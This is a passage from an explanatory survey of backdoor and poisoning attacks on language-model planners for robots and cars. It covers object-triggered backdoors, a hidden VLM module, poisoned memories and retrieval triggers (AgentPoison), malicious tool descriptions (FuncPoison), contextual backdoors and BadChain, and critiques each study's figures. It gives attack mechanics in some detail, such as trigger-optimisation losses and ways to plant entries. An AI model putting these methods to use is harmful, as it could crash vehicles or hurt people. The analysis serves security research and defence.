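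Recognizing objects is easier in the knife benchmark than in a real home because the benchmark's software draws a labeled box around every object that matters for the task, a simplification Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. The labels may include names, since one example action refers to a refrigerator as "9.refrigerator". If they do, a model could read the word "knife" instead of having to recognize a knife from an odd angle, and a bathroom setting would be unlikely to confuse it.

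The vase benchmark is the better test of vision because it has no bounding boxes. The backdoor activated in some scenes where only part of a vase was visible, or where there were several different-looking vases. But most failures on this benchmark happened because the backdoor didn't activate, often when the vase was small or partly hidden. The right action at the trigger step also varied, because the robot sometimes had to put down what it was holding first. When the trigger was a knife, the backdoor often activated correctly, but the planner then failed at navigation or grasping.

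Rewording the system prompt had little effect on when the backdoor activated, although attack success fell from 77.9% to 65.9%. So a buyer who writes their own instructions for the robot would probably not disable the backdoor. All of BEAT's results come from simulators, but other researchers have also tested object triggers for vision-language-action models on physical robots.

### A hidden module between planner and vision

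Many robot arms run on several models. A language model turns the user's command into a plan and tells a vision model which objects to find. The vision model locates them in the camera image, and a third module moves the arm. TrojanRobot, also known as Robot Collapse, adds another vision-language model between the language model and the vision model. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that ordinary objects in a camera's view can activate a backdoor in a robot arm.

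The added model receives the camera image and the planner's list of objects to find. It passes the list to the vision model unchanged unless the trigger object is in the image, in which case it alters the list and the vision model looks for the wrong objects. The attack doesn't change the planner's weights, prompt or output.

There are three ways to change the list. The table shows what each does to the command "move the knife to the fruit".

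| Variant | Change to the list of objects | What the arm tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Moves every object along by one place | Move the fruit to the knife |
| Stagnation | Replaces every object with the first one | Move the knife to the knife, which leaves everything in place |
| Intentional | Replaces the last object with one that the attacker chose | Move the knife to a person |

The intentional variant is the most dangerous because the attacker decides where the object goes. The harm a permutation does depends on the user's request. For example, swapping the objects in "put the rubbish in the bin" gives a command that the arm can't carry out.

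The researchers first built the added module by fine-tuning a VLM on phone photographs of the robot's surroundings, half of which showed the trigger object. This version generalized poorly to new settings. The second version used a large general-purpose VLM with no extra training and put the hidden rule in its system prompt. The description of the trigger had to be quite specific, such as a yellow CD rather than just a CD, because a capable model recognizes many different objects as CDs.

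The tests covered 18 real manipulation tasks and four VLMs, in simulation and on a myCobot 280-Pi, a small desktop arm. In recorded demonstrations, the arm carries out tasks such as putting rubbish in a bin, first normally and then under each variant. These recordings provide physical evidence that BEAT lacks, but they are too few to show how often the attack works in changing light or on a cluttered table.

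TrojanRobot's task is also easier than BEAT's. Its module has to recognize the trigger only once, in a view of the workspace, and the robot's own software then handles the remaining steps as well as it usually does. Zhan and colleagues also argue that BEAT's triggers vary far more in appearance than TrojanRobot's.

The attack's main weakness is the access it requires. TrojanRobot's attacker doesn't need the planner's weights or training data, but must add a component to the robot's software, for example as a contractor hired to assemble it. A contractor with that access could also write a few lines of ordinary code that swap object names on a certain date. The advantage of a VLM over such code is that anyone who can put the right object on the table can activate the backdoor without touching the software again.

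### Backdoors in the object detector

An attacker can also corrupt a perception module that the robot already has. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) does this to Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt. The attacker plants the backdoor while adapting the detector to a customer's few hundred labeled images. The adaptation uses prompt tuning, which is similar to training a soft prompt.

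The backdoor can make the detector either misidentify an object that has a visual trigger stamped on it or omit an object of a chosen kind when a trigger is near it. If a robot's planner relies on the detector's list of objects, a planner that works correctly could still choose a dangerous action, for example because a person is missing from the list.

According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), the boundaries between modules in household robots silently amplify perception errors. These robots often keep a persistent 3D map of detected objects, so a single false detection might stay in the map after the robot has turned away from the trigger.

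### Evidence of tampering

BEAT adds no software to the robot, so an inspection of its components would find nothing unusual. The hidden rule is in the planner's weights, where nobody can read it directly. Once the backdoor activates, though, the planner's log shows steps with the knife that the user never asked for. As in BALD, it also contains an invented rule, here the "KNIFE law". Zhan and colleagues count false activations by looking for such text, but the log would show the harmful actions even without it.

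TrojanRobot leaves a correct plan in the planner's log, and examining the planner's weights would not reveal the backdoor. In the contextual backdoor, by contrast, which works through altered in-context examples, the planner's own program contains the flaw. An investigator of TrojanRobot would have to compare what the planner sent with what the vision model received. When the backdoor has changed the list of objects, the two messages differ either in the objects they name or, after a permutation, in their order. Even without a trigger, the robot makes an extra model call before each search for objects, which causes a delay and may appear in network traffic or on a bill. In the version without fine-tuning, anyone who finds the system prompt can also read the backdoor's rule in plain words.

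When triggered, a backdoored detector gives the planner a false list of objects. The planner's log would then show a sensible response to that list and no altered message, so an investigator would need the original camera image, or a second detector, to see that the list was false. Robots that discard their images after each step would lose that evidence.

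## Poisoned memories, knowledge bases and function libraries

A single planted entry can mislead a planner that looks up past cases before it decides. Suppose a car's memory holds thousands of records of earlier drives, and an attacker adds one that describes a broken-down car ahead and recommends a dangerous maneuver. The record has no effect until the car meets a similar scene. The software then copies the record into the prompt as an example, and the planner may imitate it.

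A planted entry works only if the software retrieves it and the planner acts on it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), a paper on repairing poisoned memories, describes earlier memory attacks in terms of these two stages. A high success rate at one stage does not mean the whole attack usually succeeds, because the other stage can still fail.

### Retrieval rate and activation rate

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, writes the success rate of a memory attack as a product:

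S = R · A.

The retrieval rate R is the share of targeted queries for which the software retrieves a planted entry. The activation rate A is the share of those retrievals that lead to the target behavior. If R is 80% and A is 60%, the attack succeeds on 48% of targeted queries.

R depends on how many genuine records of similar scenes compete with the planted entry. There are many if the scene is common, but there may be no close match if it is rare.

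A depends on how strongly the entry's text influences the planner. It can be hard for an attacker to raise both R and A with the same words, because harmful advice makes an entry less similar to an ordinary description of the scene.

### BALD's knowledge injection

Jiao and colleagues avoid this conflict by using different parts of the entry for retrieval and activation. A detailed scene description gets the entry retrieved, and a rare phrase in the entry then activates a backdoor in the planner's weights.

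The attacker first fine-tunes the model, much as in BALD's word attack, but puts the trigger phrase in a retrieved example instead of the question. The attacker then writes a memory entry that contains the phrase but whose description, reasoning and decision are all correct. Only the phrase is out of place, so a reviewer who checked the entry's facts would find no error.

The attacker only needs to send the retriever queries and see what it returns, without knowing how it works. Because the fine-tuning doesn't involve the scene, the attacker can add another entry to choose a new scene after the model is deployed.

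The planted entry described a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on in front of the car for the highway tests, and a gray trash bin for the city tests. The clean figures in the table compare the backdoored model with a cleanly fine-tuned one that also used retrieval.

| Model | Attack success, highway | Attack success, city | Clean performance, highway | Clean performance, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
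| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 35.5% | 100%, against 100% | 66%, against 66% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.8% | 35.5% | 98.4%, against 96.8% | 80%, against 74% |
| PaLM2 | 95.2% | 35.5% | 98.4%, against 99.2% | 72%, against 84% |

In the city, every retrieved entry activated the backdoor, so A was 100% and the low success rate came entirely from R. All three models have the same 35.5% because retrieval happens before the planner receives any input, which makes the three results a single measurement of retrieval.

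That measurement is also rather imprecise. The other city tests used 50 scenes, but 35.5% of 50 isn't a whole number. The figure would fit 11 scenes out of 31, in which case the true retrieval rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 53%.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that a high retrieval rate depends on a specific scene. This is plausible, but the two tests also differ in how the scenes are described. The highway descriptions come from a short template, so an entry that names a make of car has little competition for retrieval, while the city descriptions are longer and more varied. Testing the Mazda in the city scenes would show how much of the gap is due to the scene itself.

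A very specific scene also has drawbacks for the attacker. A red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on will rarely be in the way by chance, so somebody has to park one there. The perception front end must also output enough of the details, as in BALD's scene attack.

It is also unclear how often a similar scene would activate the backdoor, because Jiao and colleagues give no false activation rate for this attack. A retriever always returns its closest match, even a poor one, so a broken-down blue van might well retrieve the Mazda entry. The high clean scores on the highway suggest that this is rare in ordinary traffic.

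In the household simulator, the planted entry was about putting something into the fridge. The planner put a knife on the bed every time. It fully completed 40% of its ordinary tasks, the same share as the cleanly fine-tuned model.

The attacker must already have supplied the model and written to the memory, but does not need to break into the running system. A company that delivers both the model and the memory could do this easily, while an outsider would have to do each of these separately.

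### AgentPoison: a trigger that steers the search

AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) plants entries in the data the planner retrieves from, without changing the model's weights. The trigger is a short phrase in the query that mainly serves to make the retriever return those entries. The planner then follows them because it imitates retrieved examples, as it does in normal use.

Each entry in the memory has a key, which is a past query, and a value, which is its solution. The attacker takes some ordinary keys and inserts the trigger into each. If the trigger largely determines the vector of any text that contains it, every query with the trigger is near these keys and far from the genuine ones.

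To find such a phrase, the attacker uses a set of ordinary queries q. Write q + t for a query with the trigger t inserted, v(q + t) for its vector, and c₁, …, c_N for the centers of the clusters that the genuine keys form. The search uses four quantities:

- **Uniqueness:** L_uni = −mean ‖v(q + t) − cₙ‖, averaged over all queries and centers. It falls as the triggered queries move away from the genuine keys.
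- **Compactness:** L_cpt = mean ‖v(q + t) − v̄‖, where v̄ is the average vector of the triggered queries. It falls as they move closer together.
- **Target:** L_tar = −mean p(r* | q + t, retrieved entries), where p is the probability that the planner produces the target behavior r*.
- **Coherence:** L_coh = −mean log p(token | preceding tokens), which a small language model computes. It is low when the triggered query reads like normal text.

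The attacker minimizes L_uni + λ L_cpt, where λ sets the weight of compactness, while keeping L_tar and L_coh below set limits. The paper gives the limit on L_tar as 0.8, but L_tar is never above zero, so the intended limit is presumably −0.8, which would require a probability of at least 80%.

The search starts with phrases that a language model generates. At each step, it picks a token in a phrase and uses the gradient of the two distance terms to find promising replacements. It drops those that read badly or make the target behavior less likely, and keeps the best of the rest for the next step. The search requires a copy of the retriever's encoder, the model that computes the vectors.

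### Twenty entries among 23,000

The driving test used Agent-Driver, a planner with 23,000 stored experiences from recorded city drives. Chen and colleagues planted 20 entries, less than 0.1% of the memory, and used a six-token trigger that was meant to make the car stop suddenly.

Chen and colleagues planted real experiences in which stopping had been the right decision, adding only the trigger. As in BALD, auditing the memory for wrong decisions would miss the planted entries.

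The tests used 250 driving samples, two planners and two kinds of retriever. One kind was trained by comparing matching and non-matching texts (contrastive training), and the other was trained together with the model that uses the retrieved texts (joint training). A retrieval counted as successful only if all the retrieved entries were planted. The end-to-end rate is the share of samples in which the planned path over the next three seconds strayed too far from the recorded one, so it doesn't measure whether the planner issued a stop command.

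| Planner and retriever | Retrieval rate R | Activation rate A | R · A | End-to-end success | Clean performance | Without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 56.8% | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-3.5, joint | 84.4% | 64.9% | 54.8% | 59.6% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, joint | 82.4% | 93.2% | 76.8% | 58.9% | 82.4% | 83.0% |

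The average success rate above 80% in the abstract is the retrieval rate. The average end-to-end success rate across the paper's three agents (for driving, answering questions and managing health records) is about 63%. Scores on clean inputs hardly changed, so the planted entries did little harm to ordinary decisions.

For LLaMA-3, end-to-end success is about 18 points lower than R · A, the value it would have if it simply meant a sudden stop after a successful retrieval. Perhaps some stop commands changed the path very little, for example because the recorded driver was already slowing down.

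GCG, a comparison attack, shows the opposite problem. With GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever, its trigger had a retrieval rate of 18.5% and an activation rate of 76.1%, so R · A is only 14%, but its end-to-end success rate was 37.8%. Most of those path errors must have had another cause, such as a mixture of planted and genuine entries, the odd words in the query, or the planner's ordinary mistakes. Some of AgentPoison's successes may have the same causes.

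AgentPoison's trigger phrase for Agent-Driver, "Be safe and make a discipline", sounds like a request to drive cautiously and might make any planner a bit more likely to stop. The most useful test missing from the paper would therefore run the planner with the trigger and an unpoisoned memory. The results table leaves the success columns blank for the planner without an attack, so it doesn't show how much effect the phrase has alone.

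### Why the trigger works, and how far it transfers

Chen and colleagues removed the terms of the search one at a time, using GPT-3.5 with the contrastive retriever. Removing either distance term lowered the retrieval rate, from 80% to 57% without uniqueness and to 63% without compactness. Removing the target limit lowered the activation rate only from 68.5% to 61.8%, which suggests that the planner's response depends mostly on the retrieved examples. Removing coherence slightly improved retrieval but made the text much stranger.

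A single planted entry gave an average retrieval rate of 62%. Retrieval counts as a success only if every retrieved entry is planted, so this test must have either retrieved one entry per query or used a looser definition of success.

The trigger doesn't have to appear exactly as planted. When it was rephrased in the query and the memory was left unchanged, the retrieval rate was still 66%. An extra word had little effect (78%), but three random letters reduced the rate to 47%, probably because they changed how the software split the phrase into tokens.

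An attacker may not know which retriever the victim uses, so Chen and colleagues optimized triggers on one retriever and tested them on others, including an OpenAI model they could reach only through its public interface. The triggers generally transferred well, and best between retrievers with the same kind of training, probably because a phrase that is unusual for one encoder is also unusual for others trained on similar text.

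AgentPoison does not require poisoned weights, but someone still has to put the trigger phrase into the query. Agent-Driver's software writes its queries from sensor data, so the attacker needs access to that software or some other way to insert text, as Gowda also points out. BALD's knowledge injection requires poisoned weights but no access to the query.

### Later tests of the same attack

Gowda repeated AgentPoison on text agents and measured R as the share of targeted queries that retrieved at least one planted entry, which is an easier criterion to meet than the original. R was 100% with the trigger and 25% without it. Retrieving planted entries without the trigger makes the attack harder to hide.

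Activation limited the attack more than retrieval did. In a test with GPT-4o-mini as a tool-calling agent, the activation rate (A) was 48%, so the agent would take the harmful action less than half the time even if retrieval always succeeded.

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentPoison on a driving agent with ten different language models, all newer than GPT-3.5. The attack success rate averaged 65%. It was lowest for Qwen3-235B, at 31%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 39%. GPT-4o-mini reached 93%, and GPT-5-mini, one of the better drivers without an attack, reached 95%. None of the ten is a current model, but the results give no sign that better models resist the attack by default.

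Six of the ten rates are consistent with a set of 41 triggered runs, and with so few runs, gaps of ten or fifteen points between models could be chance. The scoring is also puzzling, because on triggered runs GPT-5-mini made the attacker's sudden stop 95% of the time and still passed the driving task's safety check 48% of the time. If both figures describe the same runs, as the paper's definitions state, at least 43% of the runs counted as both a successful attack and a correct drive, so many sudden stops evidently pass the safety check.

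### Getting an entry into the memory

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can write directly to part of the memory, for instance because an outside company hosts it or because the planner uses a public source such as Wikipedia. This assumption is reasonable for a shared knowledge base but less so for a car that stores only its own drives.

Later attacks on general software agents need less access. MINJA plants malicious records through ordinary queries, which the agent stores as experience. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), it succeeded in storing 98.2% of these records and had an average attack success rate of 76.8%.

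Many memory systems extract facts that seem important from what a user writes and store them in rewritten form, which can remove a trigger or separate it from the harmful advice. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to survive this. The attack makes the trigger look like a name, because rewriting tends to preserve names, and joins it to the harmful advice in one statement that makes sense only as a whole. It succeeded up to 95% of the time.

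A household robot that remembers its owner's preferences has this kind of memory, and a guest could try to poison it by talking to the robot. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that software agents are easier to exploit when they are designed to write and retrieve memories more readily. If the same holds for robots, a robot that learns quickly from its household would also be easier to poison.

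There is little direct evidence on these attacks in autonomous driving and robotics. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, collected 58 attack studies up to August 2026 and classed only two as attacks on context, memory or retrieval. That count is somewhat low because they put BALD under the model supply chain. Still, most memory attacks have targeted chatbots and office software.

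A poisoned memory is easier to clean than poisoned weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that clearing or rebuilding the store removes the planted records without changing the model. This would fully undo AgentPoison, but after BALD's knowledge injection the model would still respond to the rare phrase, and one new entry would make the attack work again. Liu and colleagues also warn that deleting a bad record may not be enough, because the agent may have already summarized it or turned it into a stored skill.

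### A false tool in the function library

Some planners look up tools as well as past cases. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) attacks driving systems in which several language-model agents share a function library, a list of software tools for jobs such as detecting objects or predicting their paths. Each tool has a name and a short description in plain language. An agent reads the list, chooses a tool and writes a call in a fixed format. The software then runs the tool and returns the result.

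The attacker adds a malicious tool to the library. Its description contains an example call to the tool, written in the system's format. Language models readily copy patterns from their prompts, so the agent tends to reproduce the example and call the malicious tool. The tool then returns false data, such as a report that the road is clear.

In AgentDriver, the system used in the AgentPoison tests, only the perception agent uses the library. It sends its output to the planning agent and to a memory agent. A reasoning agent then uses the memory agent's result before the planning agent makes the final decision. A false report from the perception agent therefore reaches the planning agent by several routes, and the later agents start from false data even if they all reason correctly.

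Long and Li compared three ways to describe the tool. They counted an attack as successful if the planned path led to a collision or was more than 3 meters from the recorded path at any point.

| Description of the tool | How often the agent called it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Misleading wording | 34.5% | 32.8% |
| Example call in the system's format | 98% | 86.3% |

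The format of the description evidently mattered much more than its meaning. The 15.5% in the first row is also AgentDriver's rate without any attack, so it reflects ordinary planning errors. A 3-meter limit is strict for a three-second path, because a car exceeds it by driving just over 1 meter per second slower than the recorded driver.

A 6-meter limit removes most of these ordinary errors. The second system in the table, AgentThink, was originally a single VLM. Long and Li split it into alternating reasoning and tool-calling agents.

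| System and attack | Average distance from recorded path | Collision rate | Success, 3 m limit | Success, 6 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDriver, no attack | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentDriver, AgentPoison | 8.47 m | 3.56% | 80.6% | 50.6% |
| AgentDriver, FuncPoison | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| AgentThink, no attack | 1.57 m | 0.31% | 16.3% | 2.37% |
| AgentThink, FuncPoison | 9.86 m | 3.57% | 84.2% | 79.5% |

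FuncPoison clearly disrupts both planners, but fewer than one in twenty planned paths led to a collision, so "success" mostly means a badly wrong path rather than a crash. All the paths were planned on recorded nuScenes scenes, not in live driving.

The route the false data took also mattered. When it went straight from the perception agent to the planning agent, the success rate was high at strict limits but dropped sharply beyond 10 meters. When it passed through the memory or reasoning agent first, 30% to 40% of paths were still wrong by more than 20 meters. Long and Li suspect that the intermediate agents reinforce the error as they reinterpret it, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

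Of eight tested defenses that add warnings, markers or safe examples to the agents' text, or reword it, the best lowered the attack's success rate only from 86.3% to 78.7%. The paper's discussion names a different defense as the strongest, but that one left the rate at 84.3%. None of the eight checked whether somebody had changed the library.

Unlike the other attacks, FuncPoison had no trigger in these tests. The agent called the malicious tool in almost every scene, so the car would drive badly from the start and a short test drive would expose the problem. An attacker could avoid detection by writing a tool that returns correct data except in a chosen situation, but Long and Li did not test one.

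An attacker with enough access might not need to deceive the agent. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat analysis of robots with language models, lists a simpler attack in which a tampered skill runs under a trusted name. The planner would call the skill as usual, and there would be no misleading description to find. FuncPoison's method is therefore most useful to an attacker who can add tools to a library but can't change existing ones.

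## Poisoned examples for planners that write code

FuncPoison uses a tool's description to make an agent call the malicious tool. In-context examples can have the same effect on planners that write code. If some of the solved tasks in the prompt call a function supplied by an attacker, the planner may call it too.

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) named this attack the contextual backdoor. Its poisoned examples pair a common word, such as "slowly", with a call to a harmless-looking function. The function works normally until a chosen object appears in the camera's view. The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025.

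### A word, a function and an object

In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a car to go forward slowly and stop before the bus. The planner writes a program that repeatedly calls a slow-driving function until the camera detects a bus, then stops the car. This program looks correct, and the function does drive the car forward slowly. But the function also checks the camera for a dog, and if it finds one, it turns the car toward the dog and speeds up.

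The attack therefore has a two-stage trigger. The word makes the language model write the call, and the object makes the function misbehave. The model learns only the link between the word and the call. Ordinary code checks for the object, so the check is as accurate as the car's object detector. In this example, any dog would trigger it.

The attacker doesn't have to put the trigger word into the instruction, because users say such words anyway. Liu and colleagues also used several trigger words of similar meaning, which they chose by the distance between the words' vectors. On a small test vehicle, they trained the attack with "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully". It still worked 75% of the time with "tardily", 85% with "slower", and 83% on average with near-spellings such as "sloly".

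### Five kinds of harm

The hidden function can contain any code, so the harm doesn't have to be a crash. Liu and colleagues tested five kinds:

- **Malicious behavior.** The robot carries out a harmful action, such as driving into an obstacle. Most of the experiments use this kind.
- **Loss of availability.** An image-editing agent also generates a large, unneeded picture in the background. This raised the time per task from 3.1 to 12.3 seconds and the amount of computation about 23 times.
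- **Shutdown.** The function switches off the vehicle's motors, which worked in 82% of 60 trials.
- **Theft of private data.** When the camera sees a face, the function sends the image to the attacker. The success rate was 90%.
- **Biased content.** Asked to highlight the important people in a picture, the agent picks out only the white people. This worked on eight of ten test samples.

In the availability example, the function wastes time whenever the program calls it, so that attack needs only the word.

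### A game between two prompts

Putting the malicious call into a few examples doesn't reliably make a planner copy it under the right conditions. Liu and colleagues therefore refined the wording of the examples in a game between two language models, the planner and a judge. The judge tries to distinguish the planner's programs from those in a pool of 100 examples. Half of those examples contain a trigger word and the malicious call.

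Write x for an instruction and y for its program in the pool. F is the planner and p is its prompt, including the examples. D is the judge and u is the judge's prompt. D(u, x, y) can be read as the probability, according to the judge, that program y comes from the pool. With slightly simplified notation, the game is

min over p, max over u of E[ log D(u, x, y) + log(1 − D(u, x, F(p, x))) ].

The first term is high when the judge recognizes programs from the pool, and the second is high when it rejects the planner's programs. Optimization changes u to make the judge better at both, and changes p to make the planner's programs harder to tell from the pool's. A planner that imitated the pool perfectly would write the malicious call whenever a trigger word appeared, and never otherwise.

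The attack doesn't change the weights of either model, so it works on models the attacker can reach only through a public interface. Two further language models rewrite the prompts. They look for words that seem unnatural, explain the problem, propose variants, and explain why each variant should move the score in the right direction. They change only the natural-language text, because edits to the example programs could add accidental errors. Liu and colleagues ran 20 rounds, using GPT-3.5 as the planner and the rewriter and Davinci-002 as the judge.

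They also removed parts of this method in a test on questions about pairs of images.

| How the attacker prepared the examples | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Game with step-by-step rewriting | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Game with direct rewriting | 78.4% | 10.6% |
| Step-by-step rewriting without the game | 24.8% | 11.4% |
| Random choice, no rewriting | 20.6% | 12.0% |

The game evidently matters most, which is surprising because it changes only the wording of the examples. However, an attacker can do better than 20.6% without it. On the same task, selecting examples by perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) gave 44.8%. ICLAttack, an older method that inserts a trigger phrase at random, reached 67.2%, but with a false activation rate of 56%.

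### Household, manipulation and image tasks

The main tests covered three systems in which a language model writes programs. ProgPrompt is the household planner by Singh and colleagues whose set-up BALD also used. VoxPoser controls a robot arm with code that maps where the gripper should go and what it should avoid. Visual Programming edits images and answers questions about them, and involves no robot.

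| System and task | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Clean performance with backdoor | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, household tasks | 82.5% | 7.5% | 16% | 18% |
| VoxPoser, 13 arm tasks | 83.3% | 6.7% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Visual Programming, image pairs | 90.5% | 9.5% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Visual Programming, image questions | 86.6% | 7.1% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Visual Programming, image editing | 87.0% | 10.9% | 63.0% | 66.4% |
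| Visual Programming, object tagging | 92.5% | 9.4% | 76.8% | 77.6% |

In the ProgPrompt test, the trigger words were "put", "give" and "set". The malicious code was in a function for entering a room. When the robot saw a blue cellphone on the coffee table, it threw the phone into the garbage can. For the other two systems, the trigger words were names of colors.

The false activation rate here is the share of instructions without a trigger word for which the planner still writes the malicious call. Such a call usually does nothing unless the object is also in view, so accidental harm would be rarer than the rates in the table. But "put" must be one of the most common words people say to a household robot. With that trigger, the malicious function would run very often, and the backdoor would stay hidden only because the object is rare.

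The robot tests seem to be small, since the attack figures are all consistent with 40 trials for ProgPrompt and 30 for VoxPoser. If those counts are right, the true success rate for ProgPrompt could be between about 68% and 91%, and the attack beat the perplexity method, which reached 70%, by only five trials. The difference in false activations is clearer, with a rate of 7.5% against 25% for the perplexity method and 40% for ICLAttack. For VoxPoser, the paper claims a lead of 36.6 points over the other attacks, but ICLAttack was only 16.6 points behind.

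### Trials on two vehicles

The contextual backdoor is one of the few planner backdoors that researchers have tried on a full-size vehicle. Liu and colleagues first tested it on a Jetbot, a small open-source robot car, which drove at 1 km/h on an indoor track. GPT-3.5 turned spoken-style instructions into programs, using a prompt with 12 examples, six of them poisoned. The trigger object was a "helmet dog" measuring 122 by 173 millimeters, placed beside the lane. The researchers ran each task 20 times with the object and 20 times without it.

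| Task | Trigger word | Failures without the object | Attack success with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a lane | slowly | 20% | 100% |
| Following another vehicle | carefully | 25% | 90% |
| Parking | gradually | 25% | 95% |

The car failed in a fifth to a quarter of its runs even without the object, by leaving the lane, hitting the vehicle ahead or parking badly. If any failure counted as a successful attack when the object was present, some of the successes would have happened anyway. To correct for this, let f be the failure rate without the object and a the rate with it. The share of otherwise good runs that the object ruined is

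(a − f) / (1 − f).

This gives 100%, 87% and 93% for the three tasks, so the effect remains large.

The full-size test used a commercial vehicle in beta, built on a PIXLOOP-Hooke chassis, on a closed road. The instruction was to go straight slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. With a helmet dog the size of an A4 sheet in view, the vehicle hit the box in 8 of 10 runs. Without the dog, it stopped in time in all 10. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with only ten runs, the true collision rate with the dog in view could be anywhere between about 49% and 94%.

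The vehicle's records show that the camera software recognized the object in the eight runs that ended in a collision. It didn't recognize the object in the other two because of the distance and viewing angle. In three of the collisions, the vehicle started to warn and brake, but only in the last half second.

In these records, every run used the same instruction, and the function caused a crash whenever the detector found the object. The two misses came from the camera, not the language model. The trial is good evidence that hidden code in a vehicle's software can make it crash, which few would doubt, but weaker evidence of how reliably a language model would call that code when users phrase their own instructions.

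### Who could supply the examples

Liu and colleagues poisoned four of the eight examples in both the main tests and the vehicle trials, although they describe the poisoned share as very small. They also tried poisoning anywhere from one example to all eight, and both attack success and false activation rose with the share. Four examples are little text to write. However, anyone who reads the prompt would have a fair chance of noticing that one function keeps appearing, even though nothing in the examples looks dangerous.

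The larger difficulty for the attacker is getting the poisoned examples into other people's prompts. The paper's attacker either "infects" a model behind a public interface or downloads a model, poisons it and publishes it again. Neither method works with examples alone, because the examples that one customer sends to a shared model don't enter other customers' prompts, and a file of weights contains no examples unless the publisher supplies a prompt with it. Al Nahian and colleagues similarly object that such attacks don't change the weights. To threaten millions of robots, as the paper warns, an attacker would therefore have to write the prompts for that many robots.

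Some companies are in that position on a smaller scale. For example, a supplier of planning software may ship a fixed prompt that every robot sends with every request. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) suggest that a similar attack could also come through a hired prompt-writing service or a compromised tool that formats users' prompts.

### How much the language model adds

Besides poisoning the examples, the attacker must install the malicious function on the robot. Liu and colleagues assume that this happens in a routine software update, and that users see the function's name and description but not its code. The attack's stealth depends largely on hiding that code. In their code review, developers who saw only the generated programs found nothing suspicious, but they flagged 65% of the programs when they could also read the function.

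An attacker who can install hidden code hardly needs to poison a language model. They could put the check for the dog into the function that moves the car forward, which almost every program calls. This attack would need no poisoned examples, work with any planner, and not depend on the user's wording.

Involving the language model helps the attacker in a few situations. An attacker may be able to add functions but not change existing ones, as in FuncPoison, and then needs a way to make the planner call the new function. Requiring the word "slowly" also makes the backdoor more selective, because a tester who shows the robot the object without saying the word would see nothing wrong. And if one company supplies the prompts and another the functions, each part may look harmless to whoever inspects it.

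None of these advantages is large. FuncPoison's new tool was called almost every time without any poisoned examples, and a word rare enough to make the backdoor selective may never come up in use.

A more worrying version would leave no hidden code for an inspector to find, because it would use only the robot's legitimate functions. For example, the backdoor could make the planner call the normal driving function with a dangerous speed. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and it would probably be harder because the model itself would have to write a visibly wrong program.

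Attacks on ordinary programming assistants use the same division of labor. In *AKRASIA* (2026), poisoned examples and instructions lead reasoning models to import a package and call a function that looks like a logging function but gives the attacker remote access to the computer. This attack is more plausible than the robot case in one respect, because programmers routinely install packages from strangers. For robots, the closest equivalent would be a public library of skills.

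### BadChain on general reasoning and on planners

Jiao and colleagues concluded that in-context attacks work poorly on planners. They tested BadChain, which succeeded between 5.6% and 48.4% of the time on their fine-tuned driving models. This finding seems to contradict the contextual backdoor's success rates of above 80%.

BadChain poisons examples that include reasoning steps. In some of them, the attacker adds a trigger to the question, inserts an extra reasoning step and changes the answer to match. In a math problem, the extra step multiplies the result by 2.1. The trigger can be a rare phrase, such as "in arcane parlance", which Xiang and colleagues generated and BALD later used.

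The attack depends on the extra step. Versions that changed only the answer succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. When Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the trigger phrase, it usually described the phrase as a sign that the extra operation applied. When the examples lacked the extra step, GPT-4 described the phrase as having no significant role.

On six sets of general reasoning problems, BadChain's average success rate was 76.6% for LLaMA2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. These figures measure whether the planted step took effect, even if the model then failed to reach the attacker's intended answer. Xiang and colleagues also report how often the model gave that answer, and those rates, averaged over the same tests, are much lower. They are the better comparison for a planner because only its final action counts.

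| Model | General reasoning, planted step | General reasoning, intended answer | Highway planner | City planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.1% | 64% | 12.9% | 22% |
| LLaMA2 | 76.6% | 38% | 48.4% | 26% |
| PaLM2 | 87.1% | 56% | 5.6% | 10% |

On the stricter measure, most of the gap disappears for LLaMA2, although the two studies may have used different sizes of the model. A large gap remains for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2.

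The highway figures also include ordinary mistakes. With BadChain's examples in the prompt but no trigger in the question, the PaLM2 planner got 16.1% of the scenes wrong. With the trigger, it chose the attacker's lane only 5.6% of the time, so the trigger had no apparent effect. LLaMA2 got 21% wrong without the trigger, so part of its 48.4% may be ordinary error. Both models had made almost no mistakes before the examples were added, so the attack mostly made them less accurate.

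### Why the two results do not conflict

The experiments differ in the models, in the task and in what the attacker controls.

| | BadChain on planners | Contextual backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Fine-tuned for driving or household tasks | General model without fine-tuning |
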